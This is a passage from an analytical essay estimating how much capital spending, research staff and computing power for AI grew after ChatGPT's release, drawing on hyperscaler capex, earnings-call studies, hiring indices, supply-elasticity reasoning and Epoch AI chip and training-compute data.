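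The 21% line rests on only four years, and growth in the last of them was just 2.5%. But it also includes Amazon's pandemic warehouses, which made spending before ChatGPT grow faster than data centres alone would have. Alphabet's spending is a useful check because the company built no such warehouse network, hardly used finance leases and has figures back to 2015. The best-fit line through its spending from 2015 to 2022 rises by 18% a year. Its spending was 18% below that line in 2023, and its forecast for 2026 is about three times the line's value for that year. However, its spending grew unevenly before 2022, nearly doubling in 2018 and then barely changing for three years.

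Growth rates are much less sensitive to the choice of line. The three companies' spending rose by 67% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, and their forecasts imply about 71% for 2026. Each rate is roughly double the growth on even the steeper line. In the model, this corresponds to inputs growing faster rather than jumping once to a higher level, at least for these three years.

The growth rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch fitted a trend to quarterly spending by five companies from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 and got 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projects from this trend that the five would spend $770 billion in 2026. But 2023 was a low point, so part of the fast growth since then made up for a pause. From 2021 to 2025, the four companies' spending grew by only 31% a year, about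 the same as Voronoi's rate for 2015 to 2020.

Spending also accelerated among the wider group of companies that Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counts as "hyperscale" operators, meaning operators of very large data centres. They spent roughly $200 billion in 2022, up 9% from 2021, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy Research* (2023). Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reports that their quarterly spending rose by almost 180% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. That is about 41% a year.

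### Talk about AI and actual investment

The four companies are unusual, and a broader response to ChatGPT should also appear in other companies' accounts. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis counted the fivefold rise in sentences about AI on earnings calls. In *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, they reported that more than 30% of those sentences were optimistic and 10% pessimistic.

In their follow-up, *AI Hype or Reality?*, Bass, Dueholm and colleagues (2024) compared what executives said on the calls with the investment their companies reported in annual filings. Executives' increased talk about AI did not appear to be matched by a similar rise in capital and R&D spending.

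This study's timing limits what we can learn from it about the long run. It came out in October 2024, when most available annual filings covered 2023 or earlier, and even the largest cloud companies had barely begun to speed up their spending by then. Aakash Kalyani, who co-wrote it, returned to the question with Huiyu Li in the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026). For each earnings call, they counted the positive words in sentences about AI, subtracted the negative ones, and divided by the length of the call. They labelled a company "AI-positive" in any quarter when its score was at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. The share of such companies rose from almost none in 2016 to nearly 25% in the third quarter of 2025.

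In 2023, investment grew more slowly at AI-positive companies than at other companies. Since then it has grown faster at AI-positive companies, and in the first three quarters of 2025 the growth rates differed by about 25 percentage points. From the start of 2024, AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in capital investment by listed American companies, while investment by the others shrank slightly.

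Nearly all of that growth came from a few companies. In 2025, AI-positive companies contributed 11 percentage points to growth in capital investment. The largest of them accounted for 10 of those points, most of which came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The largest also accounted for 7 of the 8 points that AI-positive companies contributed to R&D growth.

The two studies are consistent because many companies talked about AI without investing much more themselves, while a few very large ones eventually invested far more. The smaller companies still matter because they rent computing power from the large ones, and Kalyani and Li argue that this demand encourages the large companies to build more of it. But sorting companies by how they talk about AI can't show that optimism caused the spending. Microsoft, for example, has a reason to sound positive on an earnings call because it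 sells AI services.

In the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), about 95% of the earnings-call sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to future gains. For estimating inputs, earnings calls are therefore better evidence of what executives expect than of what they have bought.

### What counts as AI investment

Official statistics have no AI sector, so researchers have to choose which spending to count as AI. Kalyani and Li note that information equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of all American business investment in the third quarter of 2025. Data centres, the part easiest to attribute to AI, made up only 1% of business investment in fixed assets.

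The purpose of the estimate also determines whether to subtract imports. Econofact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026) cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI capital expenditure accounted for 39% of American economic growth in 2025, and another analysis that puts the share at 20% to 25% after allowing for imports. Economists subtract imports because they don't add to a country's output, but there is no reason to do so when estimating the effect on AI progress, since an imported chip computes as fast as a domestic one.

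The input response, n, depends heavily on how AI spending is defined. Suppose that AI made up 10% of the three cloud companies' spending in 2022 and that all their spending would otherwise have followed the 21% growth line. AI would then have received about $29 billion in 2026. If all spending above the line goes to AI, AI receives nearly $300 billion more than that, so n is about ten. If n is calculated from total capital expenditure instead, it is only one. Ten is likely too high, because AI budgets were probably already growing faster than 21%, though the companies do not disclose how much they spent on AI in 2022. But total capital expenditure probably understates the percentage rise in AI spending, because it combines fast-growing AI spending with a large amount of slower-growing spending.

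One way to isolate AI spending is to look at capital expenditure as a share of revenue. Platformonomics notes that Microsoft's share had been 13% to 14% for years, then jumped by about four percentage points in 2023. That jump amounts to about $9 billion of extra spending on AI, or 22% of Microsoft's capital expenditure that year. This method assumes that nothing else would have changed the share, which is reasonable for Microsoft but not for Google. Google used to replace its servers about every four years but skipped the round that Platformonomics had expected in 2022. At its old share of revenue, it would have spent about $45 billion that year instead of $31.5 billion. Some of the $52.5 billion that Alphabet spent in 2024 may therefore have gone to replacements it had put off.

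Companies can also relabel old budgets as AI spending. Early in 2025, Amazon's management said the vast majority of its capital expenditure was for AI in its cloud business. Platformonomics called that an exaggeration or a very broad definition of AI, because the cloud business still needed ordinary servers and storage for its other customers. Relabelling inflates any count of "AI spending" but leaves total capital expenditure unchanged, which is a good reason to start from the total. However, the total does not show an increase in AI spending when a company moves money from warehouses or older servers to AI chips, as may have happened at Amazon and Meta in 2023.

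Money spent on AI may not pay for research. The same chips can train new models or answer users' questions, and only training and experiments contribute directly to progress. In an article on frontier laboratories' computing power, Epoch estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. S&P Global (2026) reports that training is seen as the main use today but that serving users will probably dominate by the end of the decade. If research's share of AI computing fell from a half to a third, that alone would lower the logarithm of research inputs by 0.41. A rise of 0.70 in the logarithm of AI spending would then raise the logarithm of research inputs by only 0.29. Revenue from serving users can pay for later research, but this is a slower route.

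Some AI spending never appears as capital expenditure. Microsoft rents chips from smaller companies such as CoreWeave and records the rent as an operating cost. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors put up the other 80%, and Meta will start paying to lease the data centres in 2028 and 2029. As these arrangements spread, the four companies' reported capital expenditure increasingly understates the computing power they will control.

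Circular deals, in which a supplier helps its customers pay for its products, can also cause money to be counted twice. According to Finance.ua, Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the backing of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, which spends the money on that company's chips. The $10 billion appears in both venture statistics and capital expenditure, so adding the two gives $20 billion, although the field has gained only $10 billion worth of chips.

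Counting only capital expenditure avoids the double counting, and the chips it counts are real. But when the seller has supplied part of the money, a purchase is weaker evidence of outsiders' confidence in AI, and the price may be higher than the customer would have paid without that help.

Higher prices are a more general problem, because they raise spending without adding inputs. In logarithms, spending growth is price growth plus quantity growth, so if spending rises by 0.50 and prices by 0.10, quantities have risen by only 0.40. Shortages make price increases likely for some parts. Epoch AI found that memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited AI chip production in 2025.

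Computing power has nevertheless grown faster than spending. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the four cloud companies' spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7. The two figures do not cover the same buyers, and capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power. But newer chips do far more computing per dollar, so computing can get cheaper even when a component gets more expensive. Better chips would have arrived without ChatGPT too, so n should include only the growth in computing power that the extra money bought.

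## Measuring the rise in AI researchers and engineers

When companies spend more on research staff, they may end up with more researchers, or they may pay much the same researchers more. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, expresses spending on research staff as the number of researchers times their average pay. If every company raises its hiring budget but nobody new enters the field, the companies bid up pay until it absorbs all the extra money. One company can still grow, but only by taking people from the others. In the model, only additional researchers count towards the input response, so estimating it requires data on both headcount and pay.

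### Headcounts at the leading laboratories

The most direct measure of the rise is the number of people the leading laboratories employ. The 2023 figures below come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and OpenAI's 2026 figures come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) gives the staff numbers from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

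| Company | Early 2023 | Later in 2023 | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | – | 4,500, with 8,000 planned by the end of the year |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 940 | 5,300 (September) |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | – | – |

Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. Its figures are the most reliable because they come from filings the company is accountable to regulators for. OpenAI's figures come from two people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, and Reuters could not verify them.

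These growth rates overstate the rise in AI researchers. OpenAI planned to put most of its new staff into product development, engineering, research and sales, and nobody outside knows the split. Anthropic started so small that adding 215 people in 2023 more than tripled its headcount. When Anthropic hires a researcher from Google, Anthropic's headcount rises but the field's doesn't. The table also starts after ChatGPT's release, so it shows no earlier trend for comparison.

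Headcount may also understate the recent growth in research labour, because AI systems now do some of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. This doesn't mean they did 45 times as much research, since code is easy to produce in bulk and much of it serves products. But headcount becomes a less informative measure each year that this trend continues.

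### Hiring indices and other public series

OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, publishes an index of AI hiring based on LinkedIn profiles. The index is the growth in hiring of people with AI skills minus the growth in all hiring. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) calculates its median across 27 European countries. The median was between 1.5 and 3.4 from 2018 to 2020, was negative from 2021 to 2023, and then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. Like capital expenditure, AI hiring in Europe therefore showed no sign of a surge in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

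The later rise is hard to interpret because LinkedIn does not publish the two counts behind the index. An index of 8 could mean that AI hiring grew by 10% while total hiring grew by 2%. It could also mean that AI hiring did not grow at all while total hiring shrank. Only the first case adds to the flow of people into AI, and even then, the index counts hires, so an AI engineer who moves from one company to another raises it without enlarging the field.

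Bertamini and colleagues also downloaded the index at two different times, and the two downloads should have matched. Across the 208 country-years that both covered, the correlation was only 0.45. The index was positive in 200 of these cases in one download and 119 in the other, so in at least 81 cases the downloads differed on whether AI hiring was outpacing other hiring. The provider had not announced any change.

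They mainly asked whether such an index could reveal AI's effect on jobs, but they also looked for a break at November 2022 in four yearly comparisons. In three of them, the groups were already on different trends before ChatGPT, so later differences are weak evidence of an effect from its release. The fourth, which used employment growth instead of the index, showed no break after the release. Publishing the counts would show whether AI hiring or other hiring had changed, but not why, because a slump or boom in the technology industry changes both kinds of hiring.

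Job-posting indices are a useful sign of demand but a poor count of researchers. When workers are scarce, companies post more jobs and leave them open longer, so postings can surge while the number of people at work barely changes.

Conference submission counts are easy to obtain because the large machine-learning conferences announce them each year. But submissions can rise without any new researchers if the same group submits more papers, particularly if AI helps with the writing. The counts also miss company researchers who stop publishing but keep working. An estimate based on submissions should at least count distinct authors and separate new names from returning ones.

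Doctoral enrolment is a delayed measure because most students reach the laboratories years later. Some would have enrolled anyway in another branch of computer science, so total enrolment can miss a large move into AI.

Moves from universities and other fields come closest to the quantity in the model, provided the person was not already working on AI. A machine learning professor who joins a company may get far more computing power, but the field gains no researcher and a university loses a teacher. A physicist who retrains adds a researcher. OECD.AI's figures on the migration of AI skills cannot separate these cases because they track moves between countries, per 10,000 LinkedIn members. They also include moves, such as from Paris to San Francisco, that leave the world total unchanged.

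### The contest over pay

Most of the pay visible in Anthropic's filing is in shares. International Business Times UK reports that on 30 June 2026 the company still had $23.7 billion of expense to record, over an average of about 2.1 years, for share awards it had already granted. That is roughly $11 billion a year, or a little over $2 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees in September, including those who do no research.

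Employees also held options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed earlier. The shares covered by these options were worth $98.2 billion more than employees would have to pay for them, mostly because Anthropic's value had risen. Employees would pay an average of $2.89 a share, while they and other shareholders sold shares for $25.91 in April, and the filing assumed a listing price of $74. Gains on old options reward people for having joined early and don't bring anyone new into the field.

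Options that employees cannot yet exercise make it more expensive for a rival to hire them, because the rival has to make up for what they would leave behind. About $48 billion of the option value was in such options, or some $9 million per employee at September's headcount. The filing does not give individual holdings, and early employees probably have far more than the average. When investors value AI companies more highly, hiring a researcher away from one of them therefore costs more, even if no company has changed its salaries.

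Spending on computing also pushes up pay. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and about half falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. That is around $100 billion a year. An employee who makes this computing 0.1% more useful is worth about $100 million a year to the company. If only a few people can do that, companies will bid enormous sums for them without increasing their number.

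One filing gives pay on only one date. To find out how much of the spending since 2022 went into higher pay, we would need the pay for the same job in successive years. Average pay is a poor substitute because it can fall when a company hires many beginners, even if every existing employee gets a raise.

### From spending to headcount

Economists describe how readily people enter a field by its supply elasticity, ε, the percentage rise in the number of researchers when their pay rises by one percent. If N is the number of researchers and w their pay, then N is proportional to w^ε. Spending E equals N · w, so it is proportional to w^(1+ε). Turning this around gives

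w ∝ E^(1/(1+ε))

N ∝ E^(ε/(1+ε))

In the second line, headcount is proportional to spending raised to the power ε/(1+ε). If ε is 0.5, the exponent is 0.5/1.5, or one third. When spending on researchers doubles, headcount therefore rises by 26%, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Pay rises by 59%, since 1.26 × 1.59 = 2.

| Supply elasticity ε | Extra researchers if spending doubles | Rise in pay if spending doubles | Extra researchers if spending rises tenfold |
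|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | none |
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 115% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 216% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 364% |

All these increases are relative to what would have happened without ChatGPT. Universities would still have trained more AI researchers every year, and counting them as a response to higher pay would overestimate ε.

The formula can also be used to calculate the spending needed to reach a given headcount. With ε at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers takes eight times the money. In the model with fourfold growth, a field needs twice its inputs to keep a six-month lead, so if researchers were its only input, it would have to spend eight times as much on them. This is a strong reason to suspect that staffing lags behind when spending surges. Computing power can make up for part of the shortfall, because companies can buy more chips without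 waiting for new researchers to be trained.

The ε in the formula applies to the whole field. Anthropic could multiply its staff between 2024 and 2026 because it could hire from rivals, universities and the rest of the software industry. An estimate of ε based only on Anthropic's growth would therefore be much too high.

### Evidence from research subsidies

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared changes in US government R&D spending from 1968 to 1994 with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a regular household survey. Pay rose significantly when the government spent more.

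The pattern across occupations makes it more likely that the spending caused the rises. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such gain, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

Romer gives the example of the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984, which raised federal R&D spending as a share of the economy by 11%. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If spending on each group also rose by 11%, the number of physicists grew by about 4.5% and the number of aeronautical engineers by 5.7%, which gives ε values of about 0.7 and 1.1. These values are rough because nobody reported spending by occupation. Private employers also paid for research, so total spending on physicists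 may have risen by less than 11%, which would make ε smaller. Or defence money may have gone mainly to these two groups, which would make ε larger.

Accounts of the study differ on how much of the money went into pay. Forbes ASAP reported that most of it did. Goolsbee was more cautious in his own summary, writing that "a significant fraction" of the extra spending went into wages and that standard estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. An estimate 50% too high is one and a half times the true figure, so a third of the apparent effect would be higher pay. If the estimate is 30% too high, the share is a little under a quarter.

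The higher pay also affected employers who received no government money. A computer manufacturer had to pay its electrical engineers more because defence contractors wanted them, so it could afford less research. The large AI companies may have had the same effect on universities and smaller companies since 2023. If so, the large companies' hiring figures overstate how much the field gained.

Goolsbee's results apply only partly to AI. Salaries made up most of R&D spending at the time, and Romer notes that equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending. In AI, much of the money goes to computing, so higher pay takes up a smaller share of the total.

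### What it costs to move scientists to a new topic

Companies can also recruit scientists from other fields, and a study of medical research gives an idea of how hard that is. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes reserves money for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these competitions to estimate how much funding it takes to change what scientists study.

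He measured how similar each competition's topic was to a scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied. Someone who applies for a distant topic gives up familiar work for a chance at the grant, so applications show how scientists weigh money against the trouble of changing direction. Similarity mattered far more than money. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

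The competitions typically offered $2 to $3 million. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that scientists would need to expect about $4 million before they changed 30% of their research, a common size of change in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. The abstract of his working paper on the same study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers calls small in practice, takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

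Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their work moved closer to the chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

A $4 million grant pays for a laboratory, and the scientist cannot keep the money. AI companies pay people directly, which should move them more cheaply, and a software engineer who joins an AI laboratory can keep using most of the same skills. The dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of recruiting for AI. The finding about similarity is more useful. People already close to the field respond to higher pay first, and each later group has more to learn and more to give up. The formula treats ε as constant, but in a very large surge it probably falls as the nearest candidates run out, until newly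 trained people arrive.

### Why the response grows with time

An experienced engineer can change employers in a few months and become useful on an AI team soon afterwards. A doctorate takes four to eight years, according to Romer, so a student who started one in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT will finish between 2027 and 2031. A student who began a four-year first degree that autumn and went straight on to a doctorate would finish between 2031 and 2035. In autumn 2026, nearly all the extra researchers that ChatGPT drew into the companies must therefore be people who already had most of the training.

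The supply of researchers responds more to pay in the long run because new researchers take time to train. Suppose spending on researchers doubles permanently, and the elasticity of supply, ε, is 0.5 over the first two years but 2 after ten. At first the field has 26% more researchers, who earn 59% more. The higher pay persuades more students to enter, and as they arrive, companies no longer have to bid so high. After ten years the doubled budget pays for 59% more researchers, who earn 26% more than they otherwise would have.

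The long-run response isn't automatic. The number of doctorates in natural science and engineering awarded in the United States stayed near 12,500 a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, then rose to 19,000 by 1995. Most of the increase came from foreign students, whose doctorates doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Doctorates awarded to Americans rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. First degrees in computer science had no strong trend in the 1980s and 1990s, although the personal computer and the internet both spread in those years.

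Romer blames the universities for much of this. Departments had a fixed number of teachers and had reasons to keep science courses hard, and students could find out little about pay. When his assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, none gave the distribution of graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools sent salary figures immediately. Students today can learn about AI salaries from the news, which should make them respond faster. But departments still need teachers, and they compete with AI companies to hire them.

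Foreign students add to the world's supply of AI researchers only if they would otherwise have worked outside AI. A student from India who studies AI in California instead of at home raises the American count but not the world total. National figures therefore tend to overstate ε for the field.

People who arrive late also preserve less of a lead. In the model, with the same fourfold growth and β of 0.5 as before, a full response that took five years would leave about 1.3 months of a six-month lead. Training takes so long that a boom can end before the students it attracted have finished. This happened when the NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and its growth then slowed.

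### Why an added researcher may contribute less

A surge in hiring lowers the average experience of the field. If ε is 0.5, doubling spending in a field of 100 experienced researchers adds 26 newcomers. If each newcomer at first does half as much as an experienced colleague, the field gains the equivalent of 13 experienced researchers. If the experienced researchers also spend 5% of their time training newcomers, the gain falls to 8. These proportions are invented, but they show how doubling spending could raise the actual amount of research by less than a tenth in the first years.

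Crowding further lowers what new researchers and engineers contribute, through duplicated work and waiting. The elasticity of progress, β, already accounts for this, so reducing the headcount for crowding would count it twice. But it is best to adjust the headcount for inexperience, for instance by weighting people by their years in the field.

Newcomers are not always weaker. Myers found that the NIH's targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the cost of getting them to change topic. High pay in AI may likewise attract unusually able people from physics or finance. Newcomers also gain experience, so the same 26 could count for close to 26 researchers a few years later.

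## How much computing power the extra money bought

Extra money should increase computing power faster than it increases staff, but not immediately. Companies have to make the chips, install them in a building and connect it to the grid before researchers can train a model on them, and larger orders take longer.

### From a budget decision to a training run

According to Epoch AI, a company that decided in January 2023 to spend more on AI could start within days if it had less than about $30 million to spend, by renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. With more money, it usually had to buy its own GPUs and then build its own data centres. At the largest scale, it also needed power companies and chip makers to build new plants. The table gives Epoch's estimates for each stage.

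| Stage | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of GPUs | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Fitting out the finished building with racks and networks (part of the above) | about 5 months |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Training the model | up to 9 months |

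The delays overlap, because a company can order chips while its building is under construction. But chips are useless without power, so the slowest stage determines when the new computing power is ready to use. The company in the example could have had extra GPUs running in spare space by the middle of 2023. If it had needed a new building, it would not have begun training until 2024 or 2025.

The largest sites followed roughly this schedule. Colossus 1, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), opened in August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release. Since then, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, which is exceptionally fast. The sites Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. In the small model, with fourfold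 growth and β of 0.5, about 2.5 months of a six-month lead would remain if the full response arrived two years late.

The main bottleneck has moved since 2023. At first, buyers of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, waited tens of weeks for delivery. According to Epoch AI, the bottleneck in 2025 was packaging and memory, not the processors themselves. *Microsoft earnings show the cost of building the AI economy* (Carroll, 2025) reported that by October the limits also included transformers, cooling systems and land permits. Microsoft then expected to be short of AI capacity until at least June 2026, according to CNA's *Microsoft's massive AI spending draws investor concerns as cloud business booms* (2025).

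Epoch expects the wait between planning a model and releasing it to get longer. Investors are unsure of the returns, so they tend to pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as on current trends.

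Epoch acknowledges that better benchmarks might let investors judge returns sooner, and that builders might finish faster, as xAI did. If the estimate is right, though, a visible advance takes longer to bring in new inputs as the field grows. A surge of the same relative size today would then preserve less of a lead than the one after ChatGPT.

### Microsoft's late deliveries

Microsoft had a delay of this kind in July to September 2026. It spent $45.2 billion on capital expenditure, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Jonathan Neilson, its head of investor relations, said that some outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that the company's spending plans had not changed. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that the late suppliers rent out GPUs, and that Microsoft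 now expects the capacity in the first half of 2027.

Executives have an obvious reason to call a shortfall a delay, but other figures support their explanation. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was 48% higher that quarter than a year earlier, and capital expenditure was still up 30%. The $4.8 billion shortfall was probably not a sign of fading interest in AI.

The late deliveries lowered reported spending because Microsoft's total includes finance leases, which it presumably counts only when the supplier hands over the equipment. Capital expenditure therefore reflects when capacity arrives, which may be years after companies committed the money. In July, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet started, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. That was almost twice its forecast for all capital expenditure in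 2026.

An accounting change lowered that forecast more than the delay did. In July, Microsoft cut it from $190 billion to $175 billion after deciding to spread long data-centre leases over 25 years instead of 15, and said its plans were unchanged. In October, the company cut the forecast by another $5 billion because of the late deliveries.

Microsoft also shifted its spending towards chips. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, took about 75% of the quarter's capital expenditure, up from 50% a year earlier, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Spending on these assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while total capital expenditure rose by less than a third.

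### What a dollar bought

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

By this measure, the surge in computing power began within months of ChatGPT's release. According to estimates in Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia sold about 74,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2022 and 77,000 in the fourth. It sold 212,000 in the second quarter of 2023 and 450,000 in the fourth. The large cloud companies' total capital expenditure fell slightly in 2023, so it does not show the surge.

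Some of the extra money might have come without ChatGPT, because Nvidia's H100 was a much better chip, which is itself a reason to buy more. Nvidia was shipping it by October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It does about three times as much computing as its predecessor, the A100, at a little over twice the price. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, the number of chips Nvidia sold rose 2.7-fold and their total computing power rose 5.8-fold. At the prices in Epoch's table, buyers paid 4.6 times as much, so most of the extra computing power came from extra money.

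A dollar bought very different amounts of computing power in different years, so the table multiplies the growth in spending on AI chips by the improvement in performance per dollar. The spending figures are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
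| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Spending grew far more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, but computing power grew almost as fast as it had the year before, because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which gave more performance per dollar, had replaced most H100s. From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar had improved by only 6% a year. An estimate based on dollars alone would show the surge losing most of its strength in 2025, even though the supply of computing power was still tripling.

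Better chips would have arrived without ChatGPT too, so the falling price of computing mostly cancels out of the input response, n. If ChatGPT doubled spending on chips, it doubled the computing power companies bought, or raised it by 82% if the surge pushed prices up by 10%.

Epoch's figures show no such price rise for the H100, which it estimates at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. But Epoch uses a single price for each of the other chips, so its figures would miss most effects of a shortage. Cheaper computing does count toward g, the counterfactual growth rate. If computing power would have grown 2.5-fold a year anyway, a field needs 58% more than it would otherwise have had in order to keep a six-month lead.

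### A jump in the level or faster growth

Quarterly sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown but calls them statistically insignificant. They may reflect only a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of all Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. If that was also the rate before ChatGPT, 2023 looks mostly like a one-time jump, after which growth returned to roughly its old rate. Sales at the end of 2023 would then have been about 2.4 times what growth of 2.5-fold a year would have produced. In that case, ChatGPT brought purchases of computing power forward by at most about 11 months.

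But the estimate of 2.3 includes some of the boom, so growth before ChatGPT was probably slower. If so, 2.5-fold growth is still faster than before, and part of the surge has lasted so far. Nvidia's sales barely grew in the second half of 2022, but two quarters are too few to establish the growth rate before the boom.

### Computing power for research

By January 2026, companies worldwide had bought more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million, at most about 40% of that total, according to the sum of the middle estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

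OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that this corresponds to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. In 2025, OpenAI's power use roughly tripled and its computing power grew about 4.5-fold. Its spending on computing rose only about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Of these three measures of growth, only computing power belongs in the model.

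Some of that growth went to serving ChatGPT's users. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If the 2024 share was two thirds, computing power for research grew about 3.4-fold in 2025 rather than 4.5-fold. Most of the research computing power in 2024 went into experiments, and a minority went into the final training runs of released models.

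OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth will depend much more on how fast chip makers increase production. Taking a larger share of chips, like the shift of venture funding into AI, can raise the laboratories' inputs only for a while.

### Training runs before and after ChatGPT

The longest record of computing power in AI covers training runs. Researchers estimate how many calculations it took to train each model, often called its training compute, and fit a trend to the logarithms of these estimates. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute for most models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010, or grown 4.3-fold a year.

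Estimates since then are close to that rate. In 2024, Epoch AI put growth at four- to fivefold a year and concluded that the trend had held. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, from September 2025, gives 4.4-fold for the same period. Epoch AI's newest estimate, in *Trends in AI*, is fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

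None of these figures shows a clear bend after ChatGPT, but none of them tests for one directly. They cover different sets of models, and the newest trend line starts almost three years before the release. The direct test is to fit one line that may change slope at a date T:

ln C = a + b·t + k·max(0, t − T)

Here C is the training compute of a leading model, t is its release date in years, b is the old growth rate and k is the change in that rate after date T. A positive k means growth became faster. Because new data centres take so long to build, T should be at least a year later than November 2022. However, anyone who tries many dates will probably find a change in growth rate by chance.

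The test would also miss a modest effect. If growth rose from 4.3-fold to fivefold a year, k would be 0.15. After three years, the largest training runs would be about 1.6 times as big as they would have been at the old rate, a lead of nearly four months. The confidence interval of four- to sixfold growth includes both rates, so the published data are not precise enough to distinguish them.

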